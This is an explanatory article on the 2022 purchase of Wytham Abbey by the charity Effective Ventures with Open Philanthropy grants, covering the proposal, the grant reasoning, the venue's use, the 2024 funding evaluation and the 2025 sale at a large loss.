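# The purchase of Wytham Abbey by Effective Ventures and the Open Philanthropy grant that paid for it

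## The house, the buyer and the funder

Wytham Abbey is a manor house three miles north-west of the centre of Oxford. On 1 April 2022 a British charity, Effective Ventures, bought it as a residential venue for workshops and conferences. The price was £14,976,340, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022*. Effective Ventures is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that pays for much of the movement's work. Few people noticed the purchase until December 2022, when a question on the movement's online forum drew more than 300 comments, many asking how a country house could be good value for charitable money. The charity sold the house in November 2025 for just under £6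 million, as Civil Society reported in *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

### The house

The building dates from around 1480. Historic England's entry, *Wytham Abbey and attached wall*, lists it as Grade I, the highest of the three grades of protection for historic buildings in England. The entry still describes it as flats because the University of Oxford, then the owner, divided it into 14 apartments in 1956. It came up for sale in 1991, and the couple who then acquired it turned it back into a family home. They sold it in 2022.

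The later sales listing on Zoopla, a property website, describes a house of about 27,000 square feet with 27 bedrooms, 18 bathrooms, 8 reception rooms and about 23 acres of grounds (other descriptions give 25). Only the house and gardens are freehold. The parkland and paddocks are on a lease that runs until 2404, according to Savills, the estate agent that handled the resale. The house had residential planning status when the charity bought it, and permission to use part of it as a research and conference centre came fifteen months later, in July 2023.

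Wytham is also the name of a historic estate of some 2,500 acres, including Wytham Woods, which the University of Oxford owns and uses for research. The sale did not include that estate. When a forum reader suggested that it did, Shakeel Hashim replied for the charity that it had bought the house and some land around it, less than 1% of the acreage. That would be under 25 acres, which fits the sales listing. Jeroen Willems (2022), whose question *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey* opened the forum dispute, quoted Hashim and asked whether such a small share meant the price had been lower than £15 million. The price was £15 million for the house and its immediate grounds.

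### The buyer

"CEA" in Willems's title stands for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name that in December 2022 could mean either a charity or one of the several projects inside it. Jeff Kaufman (2022) explains why in *CEA Disambiguation*. In 2011 the movement in Oxford had two main groups, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Both wanted a legal form, so the people behind them founded the Centre for Effective Altruism as an umbrella body. It became a company in February 2012 and a registered charity that November, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). Over the following years, people inside it began to run conferences, support local groups and manage an online forum, and this work grew into an organisation of its own, also called the Centre for Effective Altruism.

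The trustees ended the overlap by renaming the charity. It became the Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022 and added "(UK)" to the end of its name in February 2023. The project, which runs the EA Global conferences and the EA Forum, kept the old name. Few people noticed the change. EV Ops, the charity's operations team, mentioned it in September 2022 near the top of a post that was mainly about the team's own new name. A reader asked in the comments whether the two CEAs were now separate. The team confirmed that they were and said it had not wanted to draw much attention to the rebrand. When the argument about the house began three months later, many people were still unsure who had bought it.

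The legal buyer was the charity Effective Ventures, which was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism on the day of purchase. The conference and forum project of the same name never owned the house.

Fiscal sponsorship joins the two. An existing charity receives a project's money, employs its staff and owns its assets, so the project does not need its own legal body. EV Ops' *Who we are* lists the other services the host supplies: accounting, payroll, visas, compliance and office management. By mid-2022 Effective Ventures hosted a varied group of projects this way, most of them jointly with its American sister charity. 80,000 Hours, which had 17 full-time staff, researches careers and advises people on how to do good with theirs. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 1,413 people signed its main pledge that year. The Centre for the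 Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how institutions should handle artificial intelligence. It had moved from the University of Oxford to Effective Ventures in November 2021.

Wytham Abbey joined this list as a separate project. Effective Ventures reported that by the end of June 2022 it had a managing director and a property manager, and had hosted seven groups on trial. The charity held the project's money in a restricted fund, which it could spend only on the purpose set by the donor. The fund received £17 million. Almost £15 million of this went on the house and £373,023 on other spending, which left about £1.65 million at the end of the financial year. Once the purchase was complete, the charity treated the donor's condition as met and moved the value of the house into its unrestricted funds. Its accounts therefore showed it as owning the building outright, although it had agreed with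 Open Philanthropy on what would happen if the project did badly.

People disagreed about how much the distinction between the charity and its projects should matter to a critic. Kaufman argued that the head of a hosted project is roughly as independent as a chief executive. On this view, someone who thought the house a waste of money could blame the trustee who had pushed for it, the other trustees who had agreed to take it on, and the funder, but had little reason to think worse of the people who ran the conferences or 80,000 Hours. A commenter replied that a single board made the decisions, so a complaint about any of the projects was a complaint about the same organisation. Both have a point, because the trustees were legally answerable for everything the charity hosted and could remove a project's head, while the projects chose their own work day to day and, it seems, largely raised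 their own money. The trustees are answerable for Wytham on either view, because the proposal came from a trustee and went to the board.

### The funder and the money of 2021

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for Wytham Abbey, totalling about £17.3 million, to cover the purchase, renovation and running costs.

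Three people recur in the story:

- Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed the project and raised the money for it. He was a trustee of Effective Ventures.
- Claire Zabel was the grant investigator, the member of Open Philanthropy's staff who examines a proposal and recommends whether to fund it. She was also a trustee of Effective Ventures.
- Alexander Berger was then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive.

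Cotton-Barratt and his wife also committed a small part of the costs themselves.

Zabel ran a programme that aimed to draw more people into longtermist work. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Much of the work concerns existential risk, the danger that a pandemic, artificial intelligence or something else ends human civilisation or permanently ruins its prospects. Open Philanthropy's page lists the grant under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures lists it under growing the EA community.

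Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, when this field was unusually well funded. In her reply to Willems, Zabel recalled a "funding overhang", meaning that Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund had more money available for reducing existential risk than grantmakers could readily place. There were few grantmakers relative to the sums, and they were looking for more ways to spend the money. The Future Fund belonged to the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away very large sums.

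An interview that Bankman-Fried gave to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which a reader quoted at length under the EV Ops announcement, gives some idea of the mood. Bankman-Fried was willing to give $100 million to something even if he was far from certain it would work. He reasoned that if a grant looked good after 48 seconds of thought, and twelve more hours would leave the decision unchanged in 98% of cases, it was better to save the hours and make the grant. The Future Fund also gave more than 100 people their own budgets to distribute. Open Philanthropy worked in the same market, but it was more deliberate, and Zabel's team did investigate the Wytham proposal.

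The income of Effective Ventures, the British charity, rose from £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 to £55.7 million in the next. It would have doubled even without the £17 million for Wytham.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures said in its accounts that it expected no further grants from the FTX Foundation and might face claims for the return of what it had already received. Organisations across the field lost money they had been counting on.

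No FTX money went into the house. Hashim said this for the charity and also ruled out money from people and organisations affiliated with FTX. The published figures support him. The FTX Foundation gave the charity £1,478,708 in the financial year of the purchase, less than a tenth of the price, while the restricted fund for Wytham held more than the whole price. The confusion is understandable, because Effective Ventures did take FTX money for other work, more than £3 million according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024), and one of its trustees was the FTX Foundation's chief executive. News outlets still called it a "crypto-backed charity" in headlines even when, as in Civil Society's report of the sale, the article described the support for the house as non-crypto.

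FTX did influence the grant indirectly. In a passage that a commenter reproduced under Rob Gledhill's *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* (2024), Berger wrote that FTX's huge commitments had made resources look more plentiful and had lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar, meaning the least good per pound it required before making a grant. A funder's bar drops when another donor promises to pay for many of the best projects, because the next pound then goes to something less good. If that donor's money disappears, the bar rises again, and a project that met the lower bar may no longer qualify. Berger said the original Wytham grant would not have qualified after FTX collapsed.

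### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy commits the funding |
| 1 April 2022 | The charity completes the purchase |
| 17 August 2022 | The charity gives up the legal name Centre for Effective Altruism |
| November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 6 December 2022 | Willems's question on the EA Forum opens the public dispute |
| 25 March 2024 | The charity announces that it will sell |
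| 11 November 2025 | The sale completes |

The days of the two forum posts are those in the index on the EA Forum's *Effective Ventures* page.

In August 2022, a widely read New Yorker profile of the philosopher William MacAskill said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, of which he was a trustee, had bought Wytham Abbey "last year". The purchase actually took place in April 2022. The profile named the buyer correctly, since the charity did not change its name until later that August. Willems repeated the sentence in December, and it has caused confusion since. The most likely explanation for the error is that someone mistook the funding commitment of November 2021 for the purchase itself.

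Open Philanthropy committed to the grant five months before the purchase was completed and a full year before FTX failed. This timing matters for judging the decision, because the shortage of money that later counted against the house was not yet apparent.

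## The proposal and the choice of house

Owen Cotton-Barratt explained the project in December 2022, in a long reply to Willems's question. By then the charity had owned the house for eight months and people were angry about it, so he was answering critics. He mentioned costings but did not publish them.

### Why a venue at all

Cotton-Barratt began with workshops he had attended. The best ones during his doctorate were at Oberwolfach, a mathematics research centre funded by the German government. Later he went to a very productive one at the Brocher Foundation, on the ethics of measuring how much harm different diseases do worldwide. Researchers in other fields seemed to think highly of such places too. He attributed their success to an immersive setting where people explored new ideas instead of showing off finished results.

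He conceded that a workshop like that does not strictly need a dedicated building. But someone has to find and book rooms and arrange meals, and the researchers best placed to lead a workshop would rather spend that time on its subject. At a permanent venue with its own staff, the staff do this work instead.

He wanted people at the meetings to ask what it is most important to do in the world, and to follow the reasoning wherever it led. Effective altruism and reducing existential risk were two tentative answers, but he thought open-minded inquiry went better when people gathered around questions. Effective Ventures described the aim more plainly in its accounts, as holding educational conferences related to the charity's mission and giving researchers a place to work together on globally significant problems.

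The main aim was to have more good workshops, and saving money came second. He estimated that buying a house, compared with renting venues for events that would happen anyway, would be somewhere between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending". The result depended largely on how much people would use the house, and he said he could not get good data on that without trying. He also thought the experiment would cost much less than the purchase price, because the charity could later sell the building.

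One weakness of the plan is its comparison with Oberwolfach, which can draw on all of mathematics for its workshops. A forum member who defended the purchase put the number of people working on existential risk in late 2021 at under a thousand. The house could remove logistical obstacles, but it could not provide people with good ideas for workshops.

### Three houses

Cotton-Barratt wanted to be near the researchers in Oxford. He said that moving a little further out would have saved little, because prices fell significantly only at much longer travel times from Oxford and London. He and others looked at many properties online and visited three, the only ones they found for sale with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford. All three were country houses, which English owners often turn into event venues. The table gives his figures and the price per square foot calculated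 from them.

| | Cheapest house | Middle house | Wytham Abbey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About £6m | About £9m | Just under £15m |
| Floor area | Roughly 20,000 sq ft | Roughly 20,000 sq ft | About 27,000 sq ft |
| Price per sq ft | About £300 | About £450 | About £555 |
| Common rooms | One large room, for perhaps 40 people at most | One large room, for perhaps 40 people at most | Several large rooms, for more than 40 people |
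| Work needed | Millions of pounds and probably years | Millions of pounds and probably years | Usable within three months, with repairs to follow |

Common rooms mattered because a residential workshop needs somewhere to eat and somewhere to meet. In either of the cheaper houses, guests would have had to do both in the same room. An extension might have solved this, but nobody knew whether the planners would allow one. Wytham was also easier to reach.

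Wytham would have been cheaper overall only if renovations had cost about £9 million at the cheapest house or £6 million at the middle one, which Cotton-Barratt did not claim. His argument depended on how much an owner could recover by selling. He expected to recover a house's purchase price by selling it, but an owner recovers renovation costs only if the next buyer wants the same changes. On that assumption, most of the extra £9 million for Wytham was recoverable, while £3 million of building work elsewhere might be lost. This reasoning required the house to keep its value, but Wytham's value fell.

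Wytham was not quite ready either. In its first full year, the project repaired the electrics, heating, fire safety systems and drainage, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023). The roof still needed repairs, which Effective Ventures hoped conservation grants might pay for.

Several critics thought the search too narrow. One said that most people look at more than three flats before renting one. Another suggested Luton, Milton Keynes or Stevenage, dull towns within two hours of Oxford where a venue would cost a fraction as much. A commenter replied by describing a venue that the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian group that teaches reasoning skills, had used a couple of hours from Berkeley. Getting people there was so difficult that the venue suited only events of four or five days, and busy researchers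 rarely came for an afternoon. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, had spent a year searching tens of thousands of American listings for a similar property before giving up.

A forum member who had seen the list of candidates and visited one of the other houses called the search competent and noted that it had involved talking to likely users. This person was not neutral about buying a venue, however, because they led an organisation that was sponsoring the purchase of one near Prague.

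Cotton-Barratt's reasons for choosing the house were its rooms, floor space, location and readiness. A plainer building with the same features would have met them just as well, but he did not report finding one for sale. In a reply to him, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that beautiful surroundings make people think better, drawing on about 70 academic conferences. Some readers mistakenly attributed that claim to Cotton-Barratt. Others countered it with the example of Building 20, a shabby temporary building at MIT that became famous for the research done in it.

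### Whether it was worth £15 million

One reader found the explanation reasonable as far as it went, but objected that Cotton-Barratt could have written almost the same words if the house had cost £1.5 million or £150 million. This is the most serious objection to the case as he presented it, because he gave reasons for wanting a venue and for preferring this one to two others but did not estimate what the extra workshops were worth.

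One defender of the purchase suggested that Oxford institutes already hired hotels for so many events that owning the house could plausibly save £15 million over ten or twenty years. The objector replied that plausibility was a very low standard. Another defender pointed out that such a house would have been a wonderful bargain at £150,000 and a swindle at £150 million. That is true, but it shows only that the market sets a fair price for a country house, not that a charity should own one.

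Someone who had run events in Oxford gave prices. With college bedrooms at more than £70 a night, plus meals and four lecture rooms, a workshop cost over £4,500 a day for 30 people and about £6,000 for 40. At the higher rate, a venue used every day would save about £2.2 million a year in hire costs, and one used 65% of the time would save about £1.4 million. These figures were more useful than the general assurances because they showed how much the savings depended on occupancy.

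A rough break-even calculation, which is illustrative and not the project's own costing, shows the same thing. If £15 million could earn 5% a year elsewhere, tying it up in the house has an opportunity cost of £750,000 a year, before staff and upkeep. Five per cent is also the rate that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs event space in Berkeley, paid on a loan to buy a hotel there. Claire Zabel, the grant investigator, said that venues near the movement's main centres often cost $30,000 to $100,000 an event, or roughly £22,000 to £75,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for the grant, about $1.34 to the pound. The house would therefore have to replace between 10 and 34 of these venue hires a year to cover the cost of capital alone. Zabel also mentioned student events with venues at around $10,000, and the house would have to replace about 100 of those.

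Adding running costs of £1 million a year, a little less than the project spent in the cheaper of its two full years, raises the break-even range to 23 to 78 events a year. At 40 events a year, which the project later planned for, the house breaks even if the average hired venue costs about £44,000. That is well within Zabel's range, so Cotton-Barratt's description of his costings is believable for a busy venue. At 20 events a year, the average hired venue would have to cost about £87,000, which is above Zabel's range.

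The break-even calculation counts only events that would otherwise have hired another venue. Events that would not have taken place without the venue save no money, so their cost has to be justified by what they achieve. Because these events were the main point of the project, a break-even calculation could not have settled whether the purchase was worthwhile. The charity and the funder could still have used one to see how much they were paying for the extra workshops.

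### The venue in use

The project hosted seven trial groups in its first three months, then hired a project manager, a house manager, a chef and an event operations worker. It ran about 30 workshops and conferences in the year to June 2023. It aimed for about 40 the following year but ran about 20, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). The spending figures below come from the project's funds in the accounts and exclude the purchase price.

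| Year to June | Events planned | Events held | Spending | Spending per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (three months of ownership) | – | 7 trial groups | £373,023 | – |
| 2023 | – | About 30 | £1,993,631 | About £66,000 |
| 2024 | About 40 | About 20 | £1,115,313 | About £56,000 |

The last column is a crude measure, and in some ways it makes the house look worse than it should. The repairs of 2023 would not recur every year, and the total for 2024 includes £151,062 that looks like depreciation. A chef and an events team also do work that someone organising an event at a hired venue may have to pay for separately. The project's money ran out at the end of April 2024, so its last year was ten months long, but even a full year at the same rate would have had about 24 events.

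Even with those allowances, running the house cost about as much per event as hiring a fairly expensive venue, not counting the £750,000 a year for capital. The house also stood empty much of the time. If a typical event lasted four days, 30 events would fill about a third of the year and 20 events less than a quarter. Defenders on the forum had expected it to be in use 50% of the time or more, partly because Lightcone was filling a much smaller house near Berkeley about 75% of the time.

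Few details of individual events are public. One event in 2023 was a private retreat for researchers in AI alignment and active inference. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. The organiser said that the retreat drew some of the best people from both fields, that it was valuable for alignment research, and that the Oxford location helped a great deal. The organiser also disclosed having friends on all sides of the dispute and running an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded.

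### Open Philanthropy's evaluation in 2024

Max Daniel carried out Open Philanthropy's evaluation when the project needed more money. He recommended that the funder stop paying for it and that the charity sell the house. After the charity announced the sale, he described his reasoning on the forum, though without the figures. He had counted three kinds of benefit:

- Events that would have taken place anyway got a free venue and saved the cost of hiring one.
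- Other events took place only because the house was available. Their organisers might not have found money for a venue in time, or might have had nobody to look for one and arrange the food. The existence of Wytham may also have reminded people that a retreat was something they could run.
- Some events went better than they would have elsewhere. The setting was quiet and close to nature, several people liked the atmosphere, and the staff were gaining experience. Some groups would otherwise have met for less time or gone home each evening.

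He then asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay for all this. On the record so far, he judged that it should clearly pay less than the running costs, even if the capital in the building counted as free. He wrote that the running costs would have comfortably met the funding bar in force before November 2022.

A venue with the same record can meet a funder's standard one year and fail it the next if the funder raises that standard. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of events does 150 units of good and the venue costs £1 million to run. If the funder requires one unit for every £10,000, it will pay up to £1.5 million, so the venue qualifies. If the funder then requires two units for every £10,000, it will pay only up to £750,000 for the same events, and the venue no longer qualifies.

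In his remark about the old bar, Daniel compared the benefits with running costs only and left the £15 million out of that comparison. He did not say whether the benefits would also have covered the cost of the capital under the old bar, so his remark was not a verdict that the purchase had been sound.

Next he considered whether the venue would improve. He saw reasons to expect lower costs and greater benefits, and found this a much closer call, but was not optimistic enough to recommend more money. Reputation mattered here mainly because some organisations might stay away for fear of being associated with the house. He placed it among his ten most important considerations but outside the top three. He gave more weight to Wytham's track record, to assumptions about which kinds of event are valuable, and to the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, which limited the events the house suited. The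 buyers could have foreseen this limit, because they had preferred Wytham for common rooms that held more than 40 people, but it had only 27 bedrooms and 18 bathrooms.

Whether to sell was a separate question, because another funder might have taken over the running costs. Daniel compared the likely returns on property and shares, looked at how the prices of similar buildings had moved, and allowed for risk and the rent the charity was giving up. He concluded that no realistic new funder or change of plan could make up for the cost of keeping the house.

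### The dispute over the reasons

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had offered a different explanation before Daniel wrote. He believed the decision was about managing reputation and had little to do with cost-effectiveness. People close to the decision had seemed to him much more interested in how the house looked to others than in what it achieved. Open Philanthropy staff had also told him that they now gave reputation much more weight in their grants. He worried that other useful projects would become vulnerable to any large enough online mob.

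Daniel rejected Habryka's account of his work, but some of what he conceded supports it. If the house had scored better, he said, he would have looked harder at the wider damage to reputation, would probably have found it a moderately strong reason against funding, and might or might not have recommended a new grant. He would also have expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, or possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, to examine a positive recommendation more closely than usual and to be more likely to reject it. He probably spent less time looking for ways to rescue the project because of that expectation.

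Daniel's account of why he recommended closure is more reliable than Habryka's, because Daniel did the analysis and Habryka was inferring from conversations. The published figures also fit Daniel's account. A venue that hosted half its planned events, with running costs of more than £50,000 for each, would have struggled to meet a stricter bar regardless of press coverage. Habryka seems to be right that a moderately good result might not have saved the house, but the venue did not achieve one.

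Habryka also argued that houses like this take a long time to sell, and that until they do, the capital is tied up whether or not anyone uses the building. The charity would also have to insure, heat and guard an empty house. Continuing to host events would therefore have added less than the full running costs that Daniel had weighed, and Habryka expected the extra cost would have been worth paying. Daniel did not answer this point, and said that what to do with the house before the sale was outside his remit. The project stopped at the end of April 2024, and the sale completed more than eighteen months later.

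In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt said that the funder had consulted him briefly, as a courtesy, and that he understood the decision was based on a proper cost-benefit analysis. He had originally underestimated the costs of staff and maintenance, and was still unsure whether a very low-budget version could have worked. He felt good about many of the events and great about several, but somewhat fewer were really excellent than he had hoped. He thought the largest benefit may have been valuable events that would not otherwise have happened, but admitted that this was hard to measure and that people could honestly disagree about it.

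Even so, he was not sure he agreed with closing it. He thought the project was improving as it sorted out its procedures and learned to support good workshop leaders, and he expected a growing community to bring it more strong events. His best guess was that continued funding might look unwise by 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s, although the pace of AI development could change this. The number of events had fallen from about 30 to about 20, but that was never his main measure. He had once thought the purchase was clearly a good idea, but by 2024 he found the case for it less attractive.

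## Open Philanthropy's decision to fund it

Both Cotton-Barratt's case for Wytham and Open Philanthropy's decision to fund it depended on the house keeping its value. Claire Zabel's team estimated the net cost at a few million dollars because the charity could resell the building. The charity later sold it for about £9 million less than it had paid, not counting other costs.

### The grant and its terms

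Open Philanthropy listed two grants totalling £17,300,000 to buy, renovate and run the venue. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* gives a later total, updated in October 2024, of £17,324,697, or about $23.2 million. Neither page splits the total between the two grants. The house cost £14,976,340, leaving about £2.35 million for renovation and running costs.

Zabel called the small contribution from Cotton-Barratt and his wife a signal of "skin in the game" but did not say how much they gave.

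Effective Ventures recorded £17,000,000 of income for the project in the year of the purchase, £324,697 less than the corrected total from Open Philanthropy's grant pages. The rest may have arrived the following year, when the project's funds received another £520,204.

Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, while Good Ventures gives December 2021 as the award date. The formal award probably followed the commitment by a few weeks. Both dates are well before FTX failed.

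Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures agreed to examine the venue's impact over time. If it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, the charity would sell it and use the proceeds for its own operations. Zabel expected that money to replace some of the grants that Open Philanthropy and others would otherwise have made to the charity. The funders would recover their money indirectly, by giving less later, and would bear most of any loss on the house.

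Open Philanthropy could ask for a sale, but Effective Ventures owned the house. In practice the charity could hardly refuse, because, as one forum commenter pointed out, a refusal would have damaged its relationship with its main funder. Open Philanthropy supplied £39.0 million of the £62.0 million that Effective Ventures received in the year to June 2023. The published terms set no target for the number of events and no date for a review.

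### How Zabel's team reasoned

Zabel explained the reasoning in her December 2022 reply to Willems. Her team judged a grant by how much it would increase, per dollar, the number of promising people who devote their careers to longtermist work. Other Open Philanthropy programmes used different tests.

The evidence that events could do this came partly from a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work. Many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them, particularly events where newcomers met experienced people working in the field full time. Zabel said that other data and her team's general experience were mostly consistent with the survey.

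A survey of this kind reaches people who are still interested and misses most of those who attended an event and then lost interest. It also cannot show that the next event will matter as much as earlier ones did. Cotton-Barratt had stressed research workshops, while Zabel's test favored meetings that draw new people into the field. One house can host both, but someone had to decide how much of each to hold.

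Zabel then explained why a permanent venue might help. Open Philanthropy supported projects that together ran dozens of events a year, many of them in Britain and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the number was growing fast. Organisers who rented ran into several problems:

- Suitable venues were scarce and filled up far in advance, which made it hard to arrange anything at short notice.
- Some faults came to light only after an event had started. Zabel knew of events that had gone substantially worse as a result, or had moved to another venue halfway through.
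- Staff had to learn a new building each time, carry equipment in and out, and find local suppliers that the venue would accept.
- Cheaper venues far from the movement's main centres attracted fewer busy professionals and took up more staff time.

These are good reasons for having a regular venue, but most of them apply equally to a long lease or to an agreement with one hotel for a set number of weeks a year. Zabel did not compare the purchase with either.

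The last reason was that the funding overhang had led Zabel's team to experiment with saying yes by default to requests that were ready to go and served its main priorities, especially if they did not need enormous sums. The team also wanted to give some influence over spending to experienced people whose ideas differed from its own, such as Cotton-Barratt.

Although the request was for £17 million, Zabel's team thought the policy favouring approval could still apply because, assuming resale, the team put the real cost at a small fraction of that. The resale assumption also made the house look like better value.

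### Four doubts

Zabel's colleagues debated the size and structure of the grant, and the team told Cotton-Barratt that it was unsure. She listed four main doubts:

- Cotton-Barratt was driving the project but did not want to be the main person overseeing the property and its events over the next few years.
- Refurbishment and upkeep might take much more time and money than he had forecast.
- The process might be moving too quickly. Perhaps someone should look harder at the condition and expected value of the house, and perhaps a better opportunity would come along.
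- The plans might not be clear enough about how many events there would be, of what kind and how valuable, or about whether the house would suit enough of them.

The first worry seems to have mattered least. In 2024, Daniel had the impression that the team had run the project well. The other three worries proved justified. Cotton-Barratt had underestimated the running costs, the venue hosted far fewer events than planned, and the house lost most of its value.

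Zabel wrote the list after the public criticism had begun, so she may have remembered the doubts as stronger than they were. But she could not have added the worry about the house's value in response to the loss, because in December 2022 nobody knew what the house would sell for. Her team had noticed the right risks and accepted them because it thought the charity could get most of the money back.

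### The resale assumption

Zabel put the amount at stake in the "low millions" of dollars. She did not publish the calculation, but a simple one gives a similar figure. If the charity could sell the house for what it had paid, the net cost of the grants would be the remaining £2.35 million, or about $3.1 million, less any savings on venue hire.

The principle is sound, since someone who buys a house for £500,000 and later sells it for £480,000 has spent £20,000 on it, plus fees, upkeep and whatever the money could have earned elsewhere. Many people on the forum reasoned the same way. Even after the charity had announced the sale, one commenter estimated that the purchase would cost between $1 million and $4 million after subtracting the proceeds.

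However, the result depends heavily on the resale price. The table starts with the £2.35 million and adds the loss on the house at different sale prices. It leaves out fees and the opportunity cost of the capital.

| Fall in the value of the house | Loss on the house | Loss plus the other £2.35m | In dollars, at the grant's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £2.3m | $3.1m |
| 10% | £1.5m | £3.8m | $5.2m |
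| 30% | £4.5m | £6.8m | $9.2m |
| 60% | £9.0m | £11.3m | $15.2m |

A 30% fall in the house's value would have taken the cost well beyond the low millions. Zabel's team knew that the purchase might lose money, but thought it unlikely to lose most of the investment. Her figure could still have been reasonable as an average over possible outcomes, since a one-in-ten chance of a 60% fall adds only about £0.9 million to the expected cost. But Open Philanthropy was paying for only one house, so it could have lost much more than the average.

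### The sale

The charity put Wytham on the market in May 2024 at £15 million, roughly what it had paid, but did not find a buyer at that price. In August 2025 it cut the guide price to £5.95 million on the advice of the property firms Savills and Knight Frank. The sale completed on 11 November 2025.

A sale at £5.95 million means a capital loss of £9.03 million, or 60% of the £14.98 million purchase price. Rob Gledhill, who ran Effective Ventures, gave the sale price as £6 million and said it was in line with the final guide price. He most likely rounded up from £5.95 million, which would also fit Civil Society's "under £6m".

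The buyer paid about £220 per square foot, compared with the £555 the charity had paid. Even the cheapest house on Cotton-Barratt's shortlist, which needed millions of pounds of work, had been for sale at about £300 per square foot.

### The loss in the accounts

The charity's fixed assets rose from £1.8 million to £17.8 million in the year of the purchase, an increase about £1 million greater than the price of Wytham. Effective Ventures attributed the increase to Wytham in its summary, but the notes also list Lakeside, a property that provided accommodation in Oxford and added £1,468,679. Depreciation on the charity's other assets accounts for the rest of the difference, so the charity paid nothing extra for Wytham.

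Effective Ventures recorded most of the repairs to Wytham as running costs and added only about £70,000 of later work to the building's recorded cost. The full write-down appears in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025*. Excluding Lakeside, the figures for Wytham are as follows.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | £14,976,340 |
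| Later additions | £70,115 |
| Depreciation to June 2025 | −£452,656 |
| Impairment | −£8,593,799 |
| Value at 30 June 2025 | £6,000,000 |

An organisation records an impairment, or write-down, when an asset is worth less than its book value. This one is smaller than the capital loss because depreciation had already reduced the house's book value. The trustees already knew the sale price when they signed the accounts in January 2026, and they wrote the house down to match it, so the impairment is not an independent estimate of what the house was worth.

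The previous year's accounts gave no sign of a loss on this scale. Effective Ventures still valued Wytham at about £14.7 million in June 2024. It also described a £1.3 million deficit in its free reserves, the money it could spend on anything, as temporary because it had property for sale. The valuation was understandable, since the house had been on the market for only a few weeks. But the regulator received those accounts on 30 April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns*, when the house had gone almost a year without selling at £15 million.

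Besides the capital loss, the project spent about £3.4 million from the purchase to June 2025, excluding depreciation. That brings the cost to a little over £12.4 million, before selling fees and the last few months of upkeep. If the purchase money could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, the opportunity cost adds another £2.7 million.

The house hosted about 57 events, counting the seven trial groups, so the £12.4 million comes to nearly £220,000 per event. If a venue for each event would otherwise have cost £75,000, the top of Zabel's usual range, the savings would have been about £4.3 million. The other benefits would then have to be worth about £8 million to make up the difference.

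Gledhill first said that the proceeds, after the costs of the sale, would go to high-impact charities. In May 2024 he added that some would pay for Effective Ventures' general costs, and said he considered it a high-impact charity itself. The original terms included this use, though some forum readers may have expected the money to go elsewhere. By the time of the sale, however, the charity had far fewer operations to support. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) was turning its projects into independent organisations and expected to wind down in 2026 or later.

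### Whether the charity should have waited

Gledhill said that holding the house until the market improved would have meant speculating on its future price. The charity preferred to put its energy and resources into its main work.

Besides warning that such houses sell slowly, Habryka argued that the gap between asking prices and offers is wide, so an owner in a hurry has to accept much less than the house is worth. The charity eventually sold the house at a very large discount, even after leaving it empty for a long time.

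Haste explains little of the loss, though. The charity kept the asking price at £15 million for about fifteen months, and Daniel said that Open Philanthropy had not set a date for the sale. It is harder to tell whether £5.95 million was too low. The house sold within about three months of the reduction, at or near the guide price, so the charity might also have found a buyer at a somewhat higher price. But two property firms had advised the charity, and neither Habryka nor anyone else on the forum had identified a buyer willing to pay more.

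By August 2025 the charity had to decide whether to keep a house worth about £6 million, and the purchase price was irrelevant to that choice. At 5% a year, the opportunity cost of the capital was £300,000 a year. Looking after the empty house had cost roughly £187,000 in the year to June 2025, excluding depreciation. The house's value would have had to rise by about 8% a year to make waiting worthwhile, and by 20% a year to get back to £15 million in five years. Selling was a reasonable decision for a charity that was closing down.

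### What Open Philanthropy could have known in 2021

Nobody could reasonably have expected Open Philanthropy to predict the collapse of FTX, which raised its funding bar and led to the sale, or how quickly interest rates would rise. The Bank of England's main rate was 0.1% when Open Philanthropy committed the money and 5.25% by August 2023. Higher rates make large houses more expensive to finance and other investments more attractive, so they probably account for some of the fall in the abbey's price. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) blamed a significant fall in market sentiment since 2022.

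A general fall in property prices is unlikely to explain a loss of 60%, however. The charity sold Lakeside for about £1.2 million, about a fifth less than its recorded cost of £1.49 million. This is weak evidence, because it is only one sale and ordinary accommodation is a different market from country houses. Few people want a 27-bedroom Grade I listed house like Wytham Abbey, can afford it and are willing to maintain it, so its resale price was always going to be uncertain, which was reason for caution.

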